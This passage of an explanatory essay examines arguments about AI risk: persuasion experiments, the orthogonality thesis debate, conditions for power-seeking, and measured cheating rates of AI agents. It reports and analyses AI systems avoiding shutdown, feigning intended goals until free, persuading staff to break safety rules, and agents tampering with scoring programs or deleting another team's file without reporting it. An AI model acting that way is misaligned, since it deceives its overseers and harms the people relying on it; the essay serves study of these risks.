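| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

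(A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's opinions differ.) The one-point change in support is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw the argument. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert argument moved the people who did see it by only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw more arguments but were no more persuaded.

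The two models that ran the chatbot could persuade people. In a separate test, they shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single open conversation. How far an AI changes somebody's mind therefore depends on the situation as well as on the AI. Even a very persuasive system can have almost no effect if nobody wants to discuss the subject.

Arguing harder would have had drawbacks. Even with such a restrained chatbot, people were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Still, its instructions allowed it to mention basic income only in passing and at most once in a relevant session. A system that could plan over eight weeks and choose when to raise the subject might do better.

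### What short text conversations leave untested

Shifting answers to a political question by an average of 10 points takes far less influence than the stories describe, where an AI gets an engineer to switch off a safeguard or a scientist to make something dangerous. Most people have little to lose by changing their opinion of a policy, and the donors in the 2026 experiment were giving away at most £1. The engineer could lose their job, and might have been warned that the system would try to persuade them. Companies can also require a second person to approve the decision. None of the experiments tested people who were on guard and had a strong reason to refuse.

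They also provide little evidence about lasting influence. Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 political conversations. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. This decline would matter a great deal to an AI that needed allies for years, but less to one that needed somebody to do one thing immediately, such as send a file. Keeping allies requires building trust, keeping promises and noticing who is about to change sides, and a 14-minute conversation between strangers tests hardly any of that.

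Voices and faces were missing too. Canvassers normally work face to face, so typing may have kept them from using some of their skill. The effect may have been small, since political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than as text in research mentioned in the 2026 paper. An AI might also gain from having a convincing voice and face.

Averages can also hide the risk from people who are unusually easy to persuade. Suppose that only one employee in a thousand would agree to break a safety rule for an AI. The AI would almost certainly fail if it could talk to just one employee, but if it could talk to 5,000 who decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. It would succeed because it can have so many conversations, not because it has special insight into anybody. It would also have to keep the other employees from reporting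 it.

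## Whether "intelligence" means the same thing throughout the risk argument

Intelligence does not guarantee knowledge or persuasiveness, and the usual argument that AI is dangerous assumes that it does not guarantee good goals either. People who defend that assumption usually define intelligence as skill at finding means to an end, whatever the end is. But people who warn that a superintelligence would escape our control often describe something broader, a mind like ours that is better at everything. If the meaning changes between premises, the argument is the kind of definition trick that Cegłowski complained of.

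### Two premises and two meanings

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this objection to a short version of the argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think the first premise requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires, would presumably be better than we are at thinking about which goals are worth having. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to whatever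 goal one has. Legg and Hutter's formula measures something similar. On this view the goal is given and stays the same however intelligent the agent becomes.

Müller and Cannon argue that if the orthogonality thesis applies to general intelligence because general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, then the thesis covers only one part of a superintelligence's mind. A walker's legs could carry her over a cliff as easily as along a path, but she is unlikely to walk off it because she can also see. Similarly, skill at planning might serve any goal, but a machine that also had good moral judgement might not keep every goal we gave it.

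### One meaning throughout

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing in both premises, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent at least as reflective as we are could have almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe, since a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about it and stop. A defender of the thesis would have to say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them afterwards, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reject all four claims because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

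If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the difficulty moves to the first premise. AlphaGo finds better moves than any person, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. A dangerous machine would have to consider more than its assigned task. Müller and Cannon discuss an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an imaginary chess computer built to play as well as possible. It works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help, and that it must survive to play. To see this, it has to look outside the game for other things that affect its chances, which Müller and Cannon call widening the frame and see as a mark of general intelligence. A general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may lose a battle on purpose to win the war, while a foot soldier only looks for ways to carry out an order.

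Their example of the general gives them little support, because she gives up the battle to win the war and so is still choosing means to an end. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess, because the point is for both of them to enjoy it, is closer to a change of goal, though the adult may have wanted a happy child from the start.

They illustrate the point with a greatly improved AlphaGo, whose goal is to win at Go. Here are some thoughts they say the risk argument allows the machine to have, and some it seems to rule out.

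| Allowed | Apparently ruled out |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| I can't win if somebody turns me off | Some things are more important than winning at Go |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

A machine clever enough to see that a bank robbery is relevant to a board game should also be able to ask whether it ought to rob the bank. Müller and Cannon say the line between these two kinds of thought looks arbitrary. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related suggestion that judging which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. An agent with that ability could object to the goals its designers gave it.

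Müller and Cannon consider two further assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They complain that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The other, which they think would also need a good deal of defence, is that a machine might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. They accept that a very capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not claim that AI is safe. They also allow that they may have missed a sound argument.

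### Häggström's reply

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, because that is what having a goal means in AI. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but his main claim is that when it did, it would hardly ever change those goals.

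Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips it would make under each. If it expects to make a billion by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal. More intelligence would make those estimates more accurate without giving it a different standard for comparing goals.

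An agent may sometimes change its goal, but only when the change serves the goal it already has. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip-making machine's goal. If the machine refuses to care about ecosystems, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal at once because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom adds a case in which an agent deletes part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth.

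Häggström responds to the list of thoughts by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A claim can be accessible because a machine can consider whether it is true, or because the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that we can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The claim "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" is also false to a machine that values only wins at Go, because nothing it values changes if the number of wins stays the same.

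We could reword the claim so that its truth doesn't depend on the machine's goal, for example by saying that killing everyone would leave the world with less net pleasure. The machine could then recognize that the claim was true and carry on anyway, since its goal involves Go, not pleasure. This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, because the machine can have all the thoughts in the table even though only some of them bear on its goal.

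### Moral realism

Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If "killing everyone is bad" is such a claim, a machine that rejects it is making a mistake, and a superintelligence should make fewer mistakes than we do.

But moral realism alone would not change the machine's behaviour. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover the moral truths, and that knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls all three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but if it is, most of his argument fails. He also admits that his argument is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't notice that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips, Häggström answered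 that a machine that switched for that reason must have had a different final goal all along. That answer assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

The argument that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral is hardest to defend at the step from knowing what is right to doing it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines moral internalism, which in one strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure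 is probably lower.

Dung argues that even the strong form would not protect us. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that such a professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, only using the words. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement.

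Bostrom has another way to reconcile the orthogonality thesis with moral realism. Perhaps fully understanding moral truths does motivate an agent to act on them, but such understanding requires some faculty that a superb planner could lack. A defender of the thesis can't comfortably combine this with Häggström's assumption that a superintelligence has every mental capability we have.

A machine that obeyed the true morality might not spare us either. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the possibility that pleasure is all that matters. If so, a perfectly moral machine might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests letting this happen almost everywhere but keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

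Since nobody has settled these questions, Häggström treats them as a matter of probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the whole package is true and would keep us safe, and a 10% risk of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10%, or 7%. Moral realism therefore lowers the risk in proportion to our confidence that it would protect us, and only certainty could remove the risk entirely.

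### People who change their goals

Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people revise their goals. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often answer that people revise only their instrumental goals, or find out what they wanted all along. A lawyer who retrains as a teacher, for example, may always have wanted to be useful. Bostrom says that people may let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are, but he accepts that we sometimes change the goals themselves. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that a deeper goal could explain this, such as wanting to become a person who cares about somebody else.

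Explanations of this kind are too easy to find. If every change of goal can be explained by a deeper goal that stayed the same, no behaviour could count as changing a final goal. The claim that agents keep their final goals would then be irrefutable, but it would no longer help us predict what they do. For example, a machine that had made paperclips for years might turn out to have had a deeper goal that now required it to stop.

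Dung offers two better-defined answers. The first is that human final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That seems doubtful, since hunger strikers put a cause above food, and most of what people live for is hard to trace to a drive. The second is that intelligence and goals could be independent in AI even if they are linked in humans.

The human evidence does show that a generally intelligent agent *can* change its goals after thinking about them, so nobody should treat goal stability as part of what intelligence means. But Müller and Cannon also need to show that reflection would reliably lead a machine away from dangerous goals, since otherwise it would not protect us. People who reflect a great deal still reach opposite conclusions about how to live. As evidence that intelligence and morality go together, Dung mentions the computer scientist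 Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Yet two Nobel Prize-winning physicists, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were committed Nazis.

### Agents without one fixed goal

Häggström's reply works most simply for an agent with a single final goal that never changes by accident. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* similarly notes that Bostrom answers some criticisms by appealing to stable, overwhelming final goals, and that he says only that a superintelligence *could* have them.

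The reply can still hold for a machine with several goals. If it valued one stamp as much as ten paperclips, it could judge any proposed change by that exchange rate, and would normally keep the rate. The reply is weaker for an agent that hasn't settled how its goals compare. Someone who values both loyalty and honesty, but has never had to choose between them, can't judge a change by her present goals, because they give different answers. Thinking about the conflict may leave her with priorities she didn't have before. Many human changes of heart seem to happen this way, and a machine whose goals came from a messy training process might change its goals similarly.

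Häggström uses an idea from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong to discuss what might happen to such an agent. In this picture, an agent's goal changes as the agent reflects, until it reaches a goal that it keeps. Nearly every goal is a possible stopping point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one is if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There could also be a moderate number of stopping points, some good for people and some terrible, with the starting goal determining which one the agent reaches. In that case, developers would have less choice about a machine's eventual goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but their choice would still matter a great deal.

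Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the reply even for an agent with one clear goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a machine wants paperclips until noon and stamps afterwards. It makes paperclips all morning and stamps all afternoon, so it always pursues the goal it has at the time. The change of goal makes it worse at producing paperclips, but only once it has stopped wanting them.

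Southan and colleagues may be right about what rationality requires, but Häggström's prediction can still hold. If the machine always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips, it won't switch goals when it has the option, whether or not switching would be irrational. The challenge matters more for machines that choose their actions differently because, if Southan and colleagues are right, no general rule of rationality requires those machines to keep their goals. Anyone who predicts that such a machine will protect its goals has to show that something in the machine makes it do so.

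### Common sense and values

Melanie Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from values. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to its old level and decides to get rid of all the people. She thinks a machine that did this would lack common sense, so it couldn't be generally intelligent. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from reasoning. She says she can't prove this.

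In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she adds that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until somebody inserts them. She expects a generally intelligent machine's goals to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing, as ours do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues from biology that evolved intelligence has values built into it, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

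These are reasons to expect an intelligent machine to have *some* values, but not necessarily ours. A tiger's needs shape what it learns without making it kind to deer. The orthogonality thesis also isn't a claim that a machine starts without goals and gets them later. If Mitchell is right that people can't easily choose a machine's goals, the danger might be greater, because developers would have less control over how the machine turned out.

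The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to the facts and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. He cites the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, machines that became superintelligent would probably acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung replies that a machine could be able to reason about morality without being motivated to act on it. That may not answer Railton, since being responsive to other people's suffering could well include being moved by it. But Railton's evidence is about human brains, and nobody knows whether machines have to learn in the same way.

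### Understanding without caring

Mitchell calls the climate example a case of the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". In a public debate on AI risk, she said it was a mistake to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every way but couldn't understand why they had asked it to fix the climate.

She is right that a superintelligence would know nobody wanted it to solve climate change by killing them. Her objection would refute the argument if the danger depended on the machine being stupid enough to take its instructions too literally. But a machine can understand a wish without having the goal of fulfilling it, just as a con artist understands what his victim wants better than most people do and still cheats him.

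In *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with an AI that wants to make tiny cubes of titanium. They say it could "ace a written exam on ethics" without its answers affecting what it did. They compare it to a parent who has to sell titanium cubes to feed the family, and who doesn't stop on realising that cubes are boring. They argue that whatever reasoning allows the parent to make cubes for money could exist in another mind that made cubes for their own sake. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it leaves open whether anybody is likely to build one.

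A machine's understanding could also help make it safe. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that early writers on AI safety expected machines to learn so fast that people would have to set their goals before the machines understood anything. Neural networks have turned out to learn more gradually. Developers could pause training once a system has a good grasp of an idea such as human flourishing, and then make that idea its goal. This would let them use the machine's knowledge to define a goal too complicated to write down. The essay admits that the match with human values would be loose and might not survive further learning. But if the method works, Mitchell's opponents are wrong to treat a machine's understanding as irrelevant, because developers could use it to set good goals even though it doesn't produce them by itself.

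### An undefended premise

Müller and Cannon have found a real fault in the argument as they state it. Anyone who imagines a wise, reflective mind in the first premise and a single-minded calculator in the second is not entitled to the conclusion. But the fault is easy to mend by describing one ability and keeping to it:

1. People may build AI that is far better than they are at achieving goals in the real world, and may be unable to control it.
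2. AI with that ability could have goals that conflict with human survival.
3. So such AI poses an existential risk.

No term in this argument changes its meaning, and the word "intelligence" doesn't appear. Müller and Cannon's challenge is now a reason to doubt the second premise, because a machine with such wide ability might also reflect on morality, and this might change its goals. Whether that would happen depends on how minds work, so a definition can't settle it. Defining intelligence to include having good goals would make the orthogonality thesis false, but it wouldn't make any machine safer.

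Dung says that to refute the thesis, someone would have to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. He thinks current AI provides some evidence for the thesis. Developers can train a system to earn almost any reward, including worthless ones. For example, some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points and ignoring the game. But he leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks using an arbitrary reward, and he is less sure that the reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

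Even a complete defence of the thesis would show only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes this possibility claim from the much stronger claim that all goals are about equally likely in an intelligent agent. The second premise above is likewise only that AI *could* have dangerous goals.

Häggström thinks this is enough, because a risk is any probability above zero. But by that standard, a one-in-a-trillion chance would make the conclusion true, and few people would worry about it. He says he means a much larger risk, around 10% over the next hundred years. An argument about what is possible can't establish a number like that, because it depends on which goals the AI that people actually build is likely to have.

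## What a level of capability tells us about goals and behaviour

Most definitions of AGI describe a system's capabilities but leave open what it will do with them. Similarly, knowing that a locksmith can open your front door tells you very little about whether he will. To predict his behaviour, you would need to know whether he wants anything in your house, what he thinks of burglary, and how likely he is to get caught. Predicting an AGI's behaviour requires similar facts about its goals, values and circumstances.

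### When seeking power makes sense

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) classes many of the means in the instrumental convergence thesis, including survival, resources and information, as power, because each makes an agent better able to achieve its goals. But a system can be very capable without having any use for power.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI would have to meet before it sought power in the way people fear. The table gives a simplified version, with a judgement on whether great ability alone would meet each condition.

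| Condition | Is great ability enough? |
|---|---|
| It can make plans and choose between them | Usually, since most broad definitions of AGI include planning |
| Its plans drive what it does, and it sticks to them | No |
| It notices that power or survival would help | Mostly, since this takes knowledge of the world |
| It cares about bringing about some outcome in the world | No |
| It cares about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful | No |
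| Seeking power looks better to it than the alternatives | Partly, since ability raises its chance of success |

Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks that people want AI to do don't meet the condition about time, because they are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might work faster with a thousand stolen computers, but it has no time to steal them. Other tasks, such as helping a company grow over the next five years, may be long enough.

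To explain the last condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. An AI's decision would depend on similar things. Suppose it values its ordinary work at 60, having power at 100, the dishonesty needed to get power at −20, and a failed attempt at −50. If it has a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth

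0.5 × (100 − 20) + 0.5 × (−50) = 15

so the AI does better by carrying on with its work. The attempt becomes worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 85%.

Greater ability can therefore change what an AI does without changing its goals. An AI that behaves well because an attempt to take power would probably fail may stop behaving well once the attempt would probably succeed. Carlsmith says that much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure, and if it disliked one route to power, it could probably find another, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough to make it seek power. Its goals would still matter, because with the numbers above, certain success is worth 80, and an AI that valued its ordinary work at 90 would prefer the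 work.

How people treat an AI also affects whether it has reason to take risks. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, suggest that AI systems might live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them and frustrate most of their goals. An AI with little to lose would have more reason to take risks. They offer this as one consideration that lowers the chance of a good outcome, not as proof of a bad one.

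### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

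Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people who want money don't want to rule the world. The usual argument that AI is dangerous depends on the last claim, but Bostrom's reasoning about useful means directly supports only the first.

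Some researchers have tried to use mathematics to connect capability to goals and behaviour. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Roughly, under most ways of assigning the rewards, an agent does best by keeping more options open. Shutdown leaves it no further options, so under most assignments it does best by avoiding shutdown.

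For example, suppose a machine can shut down, or stay on and end up in either a library or a workshop, and its goal depends only on the outcome. We can assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes in six orders. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If the machine could go to ten places instead of two, staying on would be best in ten out of every eleven orders.

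Thorstad objects that this result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. Suppose we replace it with ten harmless kinds of rest that the machine can never leave, such as counting sheep. With only the library and the workshop as alternatives, ten out of twelve cases favour rest. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make most machines safe by offering them this "Dreamland". If a sensible machine would see little difference between the ten kinds of rest, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

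The count also leaves out how likely each goal is. Most possible arrangements of a car's parts would not drive, but most cars do, because manufacturers don't arrange the parts at random. Developers have much less control over an AI's goals than manufacturers have over a car, but that is a reason to study what training does, and the theorem does not describe training.

Even the assumption that an AI's goals are random does not settle whether it would favour its own survival. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that an agent with random desires would lean towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. But he would not give "better than even odds" that it would make choices that promote its own survival. Cappelen and colleagues point out that such results assume total ignorance about what the AI wants, and that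 stronger conclusions may follow if we know more about its circumstances.

### Why capable systems might have goals

The conditions for seeking power include caring about outcomes and planning to achieve them, so the argument also needs a reason to expect goal-directed systems. Grace lists economic demand, machine learning and coherence as reasons to expect them.

Economic demand is the simplest reason to expect capable AI systems to have goals. A goal-directed system saves more labour because the user can give it an objective and let it work out the steps, instead of working them out and asking for each one. Companies are trying to build AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long project, and Carlsmith argues that a system able to do this well would have to plan, stick to its plans and aim at results.

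Training might also produce goals that nobody asked for. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained to be harmless could interpret harmlessness as minimising harm even in the distant future. It would then have a long-term goal, although its developers only wanted polite and careful answers.

Coherence arguments start from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose somebody prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges, and oranges to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Someone else could sell them three swaps in a row, leaving them with the original fruit and three pennies fewer. An agent that noticed this would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. If it succeeded completely, it would act as a utility maximiser, always choosing whatever it expected to lead to the most valuable outcome by a single fixed standard.

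Grace mainly objects that "goal-directed" is vague too, and that these reasons may support different kinds of goal-directedness. Utility maximisation is the kind that makes a large class of goals dangerous. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could agree on red cubes but might still fight over the energy needed to make them. A system that only tends to bring about some result need not behave like this, because it may ignore many opportunities to get more of that result.

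Grace describes a spectrum that begins with an ordinary thermostat. A smarter thermostat might also open and close the windows. Far along the spectrum is a system that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations would be impossibly long, so Grace calls everything on the spectrum a "pseudo-agent", including people. A house-tidying robot could run on a huge list of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house without searching for new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

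Grace's objections apply to all the reasons for expecting AGI to have goals. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strong maximisers are hard to use without causing damage, customers will presumably want something milder, though Grace adds that they may still want more goal-directedness than is good for everyone else, who would suffer some of the side effects. Systems may not become coherent on their own, since an inconsistent system can repair one preference and remain just as inconsistent. Even if all these pressures are real, we still need to find out how strong they are and how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster.

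Writing in 2022, Grace thought AI might turn out less dangerous if, for example, the economy mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Demand has since expanded beyond such systems. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes autonomous agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. Grace's point about degrees still applies, because a company that wants an AI to make it profitable wants something like a good manager, who knows when to stop.

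### Great ability without long-term goals

Some researchers think developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without building an agent with broad goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One service might design a bridge, another might test the design, and people would decide whether to build it. Some services would develop new services, so AI could help improve AI without any single system having plans for the future. The whole collection could do any task people wanted done, which would make it general by most definitions.

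Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that forms theories to explain what it observes and another that uses these theories to answer questions. It would give its answers as probabilities and have no preference about what happened next. Researchers could use it to speed up science. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI, blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm.

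These designs are good evidence that great ability doesn't logically require long-term goals. A Scientist AI might qualify as a Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's grid, which doesn't require autonomy, but it would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter. Carlsmith, who is very worried about AI agents, also thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that don't meet his conditions.

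The usual reply is that users will want agents. A business that can ask an AI how to raise its profits would often rather have the AI do it. Turning a question-answering system into an agent may also be easy. A short program could repeatedly ask the system which action would raise profits most, then carry out the answer. As Carlsmith notes in a related discussion, an agent made of separate parts is still an agent as a whole. Drexler's services could form an agent if a company connected them and removed the people who made the decisions.

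This reply is plausible, but it is a prediction about customers, companies and laws. Governments could restrict agents, or insurers could refuse to cover them. Learning that a system qualified as AGI would tell us little about whether either would happen.

### A confident case from training

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the most confident case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. A driver on the way to the airport predicts that the bridge will be busy and steers by taking the tunnel. Drivers who predict well tend to agree about how busy the bridge will be, because there is a fact about it, but they can still be going to different places. On this definition, a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its aims, but the definition doesn't specify what those aims would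 be.

Yudkowsky and Soares fill that gap with an argument about training. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until an AI system's outputs score well. Developers don't write the system's goals into it, and nobody understands most of what the numbers do. Training on hard tasks favours systems that keep trying and find ways round obstacles, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect successful systems to act as if they want things. But many different goals could produce the same good scores in training, and developers can't easily tell which ones they have produced.

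Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet food was a good source of energy. Their descendants invented contraception and sweeteners with almost no calories. People had ended up wanting things that used to go along with having descendants, and once they had more options, they could get those things without having descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI, on a larger scale. They think very few of the strange goals training might produce would be best served by a world with people in it, and therefore that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

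None of this depends on a definition of AGI. The weak point is how much the goals that training produces differ from those developers intend.

Thorstad replies to such arguments that some misalignment is almost certain, but that it need not be catastrophic. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. He accepts that training has gone wrong in experiments. In one, a program trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. But these were mostly very simple systems. He argues that a system trained on text about nearly every area of human life is much less likely to make such mistakes, because its training covers many more situations.

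Grace makes a similar point about Yudkowsky's older claim that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with all our values except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace replies that a face also looks very wrong without a nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they write a list from memory.

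Grace's comparison suggests that an AI could learn what our values are, but not that it would share them. She allows for a version of this problem, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own.

Thorstad's evidence has the same weakness. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, and it answered no, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do given the opportunity.

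Unlike evolution, however, developers can test a model in many situations and retrain it. The comparison with evolution supports a serious worry that training will produce the wrong goals, but it does not show that the gap between intended and actual goals will always be lethal, or that developers will never notice it first. The claim in the book's title depends on something close to both.

### How often current models cheat

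Researchers can now measure some of the behaviour in dispute. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

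| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All six are recent general-purpose models, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The rates for two of Google's models differ by a factor of about eight. Someone who knew only that a system was "about as capable as a leading model of 2026" could not have predicted whether it would cheat almost never or more than half the time.

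The smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, and Faisal reports a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The models in the table differ in size, training data, safety training and much else, so we can't tell which of these caused the differences in cheating, or conclude that more capable models cheat less. A controlled comparison would change only one model's ability and measure its conduct before and after. Anthropic warns in an account of its own audits that one model may seem to fail more often than another partly because the researchers have not found the situation in which the other would fail. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is in a test.

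In tests of hacking skill, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not reliably cheat more or less often. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, its report on the tests, concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, so recognising a rule did not ensure that the model followed it.

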